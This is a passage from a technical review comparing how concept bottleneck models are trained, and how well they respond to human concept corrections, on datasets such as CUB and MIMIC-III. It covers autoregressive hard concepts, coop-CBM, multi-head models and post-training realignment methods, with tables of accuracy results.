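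Singhi and colleagues say intervention-aware models are better than all earlier methods when people correct concepts. Their experiments with these models test whether a later repair step improves them further, so they don't show how the models compare with a well-tuned independent model.

### Hard concepts without the loss of accuracy

Hard concepts prevent the head from using small differences between probabilities, but they usually reduce accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute this loss to two causes. The concepts may omit information about the label, and a concept predictor that treats each concept separately can't represent how the concepts depend on one another.

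They address the second problem with an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts already predicted. In the earlier example, the image shows that exactly one of two concepts is present, but not which one. The predictor draws the first concept's value at random and then gives the second the opposite value. The model averages the head's output over 200 such samples.

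A correction can then change the predictions for other concepts too. If a person confirms that the second concept is present, the model weights each sample by the probability that the second concept is present given the concepts before it. Samples in which the first concept is present get a weight of zero, so the model also predicts that the first concept is absent.

Havasi and colleagues tested this on CUB and on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records. The MIMIC-III task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", that they derived from patients' vital signs. The concepts determine the label in both datasets, so missing concepts can't explain the differences. In the table's concept column, a photograph counts as correct only if all 112 concepts are right. Training times are approximate and equal the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

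| Model | CUB task accuracy | All CUB concepts right | MIMIC task accuracy | CUB training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 0.9 hours |
| Soft joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 hours |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 2.1 hours |
| Hard autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% | 4.6 hours |

On CUB, the hard model scored 3.2 points below the joint model, and the autoregressive predictor recovered 2.2 of those points. On MIMIC, it closed the whole gap and slightly outperformed the joint model. It also had the best correction curves on both datasets, whereas the soft sequential and joint models got worse as Havasi and colleagues corrected more concepts.

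Both hard models are independent models, since g and f train separately on true concepts. The results therefore suggest that independent training can be both accurate and responsive if g is flexible enough. However, the comparison with the soft independent model exaggerates the gain, because that model has a linear head and trained for 60 epochs, while the hard models have two-layer heads and trained for 150 or 200. The soft model's accuracy is also about three points below the 76.0% that Koh and colleagues reported for independent training. The autoregressive model is still 5.7 points above 76.0%.

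Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou found nearly the same difference on CUB, with 81.6% for an autoregressive model and 76.0% for an independent one. Their standard model reached 82.3%. But the autoregressive model predicted only 94.2% of individual concept values correctly on average, compared with 96.6% for the independent model. This can happen because concept values on CUB belong to the species, so an autoregressive predictor gets every value right if it picks the right species and many wrong if it doesn't. Its advantage may be smaller when concepts vary between images of the same class.

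To compensate for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed binary units, 20 on MIMIC and 100 on CUB. They train the head on the true concepts together with sampled values of these units, and train the units with the label loss. When they removed some concepts from the training data, this model matched the accuracy of a joint model without a side channel. Corrections remained about as effective as with the full set of concepts, except on CUB when only one or two groups of concepts were available.

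With a side channel, the named concepts no longer fully explain the model's answer. Havasi and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate the unnamed units from the named concepts alone. When the model uses these estimates, its answer depends only on the named concepts, but its accuracy falls to about that of a model with no side channel. Developers can choose whether to use the estimates at test time without retraining the model.

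### Other ways to add the label loss

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* tests a hybrid schedule that adds the label loss halfway through training. Task and concept accuracy were generally between those of sequential and joint training. The paper doesn't compare the schedule with independent training or measure how the trained model responds to human corrections. The head never trains on true concepts, so there is no direct reason to expect it to respond better to them.

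The paper tests robustness to attacks instead. In one test, an attacker changes an image imperceptibly to remove a concept without changing the predicted label. On CUB, this succeeded for 66% of concepts in joint models, 59% in hybrid models and 56% in sequential models. The order was reversed in a test on the knee x-rays (OAI), where the attacker tried to change all the findings at once. The average change was 1.06 for the sequential model, 0.70 for the hybrid and 0.57 for the joint model. The hybrid schedule is therefore a compromise on robustness as well, and the most robust regime depends on the attack.

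Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's model, coop-CBM, adds an extra output that predicts the label directly from the features used to predict the concepts. The final head still receives only the concepts. The extra label loss can therefore train g's features to distinguish classes without storing class information in the concept values. The total loss is the sum of the concept loss, the extra label loss and the final label loss, so the final label loss can still change the concepts, as in ordinary joint training.

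They also propose a concept orthogonal loss, which pushes the features of two images to be similar when the images share a concept value and close to perpendicular when they don't. The table gives results on CUB.

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept accuracy with orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3% | – | – |
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 93.2% | 96.4% |
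| coop-CBM | 83.6% | 93.9% | 97.3% |

The orthogonal loss raises coop-CBM's task accuracy to 84.1%. Its lead over the standard model may come from the concept annotations rather than the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues' multi-task network reached a similar 83.8%, although in a different implementation.

The independent baseline here matches the 2020 result exactly, so coop-CBM's 7.6-point lead in task accuracy does not come from an unusually weak baseline. Its response to corrections is less clear. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report that random corrections improved its accuracy, especially on the tumour images in TIL. They also found that thresholding the concepts at test time lowered its CUB accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.0%, which they took to indicate little leakage. But thresholding leaves g's mistakes in place, while a person would replace them with true values that the head was never trained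 on.

The extra label loss might work with an independent head too. Developers could train g on the concepts and the extra label, then fit f to the true concepts. The head would respond to corrections like any other independent head, and the better features might make its inputs more accurate. None of the results above come from this combination.

### Separate heads for different numbers of concepts

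Chen and colleagues built a model with separate heads for the top eight, 16 or more ranked concepts, and trained it both jointly and strictly sequentially. With 16 concepts, the sequential version classified 72.09% of the birds correctly and the joint version 63.24%. With all 112, the two were nearly equal. Sending label gradients to g therefore did not help here and may have hurt accuracy when the head had few concepts to use.

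Chen and colleagues' sequential version can still leak information, although they call it free of leakage. The label loss can't change its concepts, but its heads train on soft concept predictions and can use extra information in them, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. With 112 concepts, its accuracy was 73.75%, higher than Chen and colleagues' independent model (70.38%) but lower than Koh and colleagues' (76.0%), so the result doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned independent model. Chen and colleagues don't report how the sequential version responds to corrections.

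Their joint model suggests another way to avoid mixing predicted and corrected values. After a person corrects the first 16 concepts, the head for those 16 can compute the label from corrected values alone. This head was right 88.71% of the time, compared with 83.03% for the full head, which received 16 corrected values and 96 predicted ones. With 32 corrected concepts, the accuracies were 98.46% and 91.92%.

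The smaller head discards everything g predicts about the remaining concepts, which lowers accuracy when people have corrected only a few. In a version that shares weights between heads, the eight-concept head reached 55% accuracy with corrected values, while the full head reached 73% with no corrections. A developer would need to keep using the full head until the person has corrected enough concepts. The method also requires people to follow the fixed ranking, even if they notice a mistake further down the list.

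### Repairs after training

A trained network may also be adapted to respond to corrections. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) starts from a network without a bottleneck and uses a probe to predict the concepts from its internal activations. To apply a correction, the method searches for activations close to the original ones that lead the probe to predict the corrected concepts. The later layers then compute a new label from these activations. This offers a way to change a concept inside such a network, which Koh and colleagues had said was unclear how to do.

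The paper defines a model's intervenability as the label loss before correction minus the label loss after it. Fine-tuning the network to maximise this difference alone could make its ordinary predictions worse, because a higher loss before correction also increases the difference. The method therefore subtracts intervenability from the ordinary label loss and minimises the result:

loss before − (loss before − loss after) = loss after

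The loss before correction cancels, so this version trains the later layers only on corrected activations. A more general version minimises (1 − β) × loss before correction + β × loss after correction, which reduces to the first version when β = 1. The earlier layers don't change then, so the probe stays valid and developers can still use the activations for other tasks. With a smaller β, the earlier layers also train, and developers have to keep refitting the probe as the activations change.

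Fine-tuning at β = 1 risks lowering accuracy before correction, much as independent training does, because the ordinary label loss no longer protects that accuracy. The risk is smaller when the simulated corrections change only a few concepts, since the activations then stay close to their original values. The natural baseline is the same network before fine-tuning, but improving on it doesn't show that the fine-tuned network is better than a well-tuned independent model trained with the same concept annotations.

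Singhi and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and add a small network between g and f. Each time a person corrects a concept, this network updates the concepts they haven't checked and keeps the corrected values fixed. If the person confirms that a bird has white wings, the network can raise the probability of a white belly. It is trained to predict the true concepts from simulated sequences of corrections, so it needs no annotations beyond those already used for g.

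The table shows average accuracy over the sequence of corrections, first for the ordinary model and then with this realignment.

| Model | CUB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.8% → 95.7% | 35.0% → 35.3% | 98.9% → 99.3% |
| Sequential | 87.9% → 89.7% | 35.1% → 35.5% | 98.4% → 98.8% |
| Joint | 92.2% → 93.2% | 34.1% → 34.2% | 97.4% → 98.0% |
| Concept embedding | 90.1% → 91.4% | 49.5% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 99.2% |

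Realignment improves the concepts more than the labels. With realignment, reducing the sequential model's concept loss to a tenth took 11 corrections instead of 23 on CUB, and about 16 instead of more than 60 on AwA2. Both datasets are favourable cases, because all images of a class have the same concept values and a few corrections reveal most of the others.

Realignment can't fix a head that responds badly to true values, because once a person has corrected every concept, the added network has nothing left to change. The sequential model on CUB therefore still reaches only 93.9%, though it needs about 16 corrections to get there instead of 24. The added network also adapts to the order of corrections used in training. When Singhi and colleagues trained it on corrections that started with the most uncertain concepts and tested it on random ones, it helped less than a network trained on random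 corrections.

An independent model without any repair averages 94.8% on CUB, more than the other three models reach with realignment. Realignment also improves the independent model on all three datasets, so developers can use both together.
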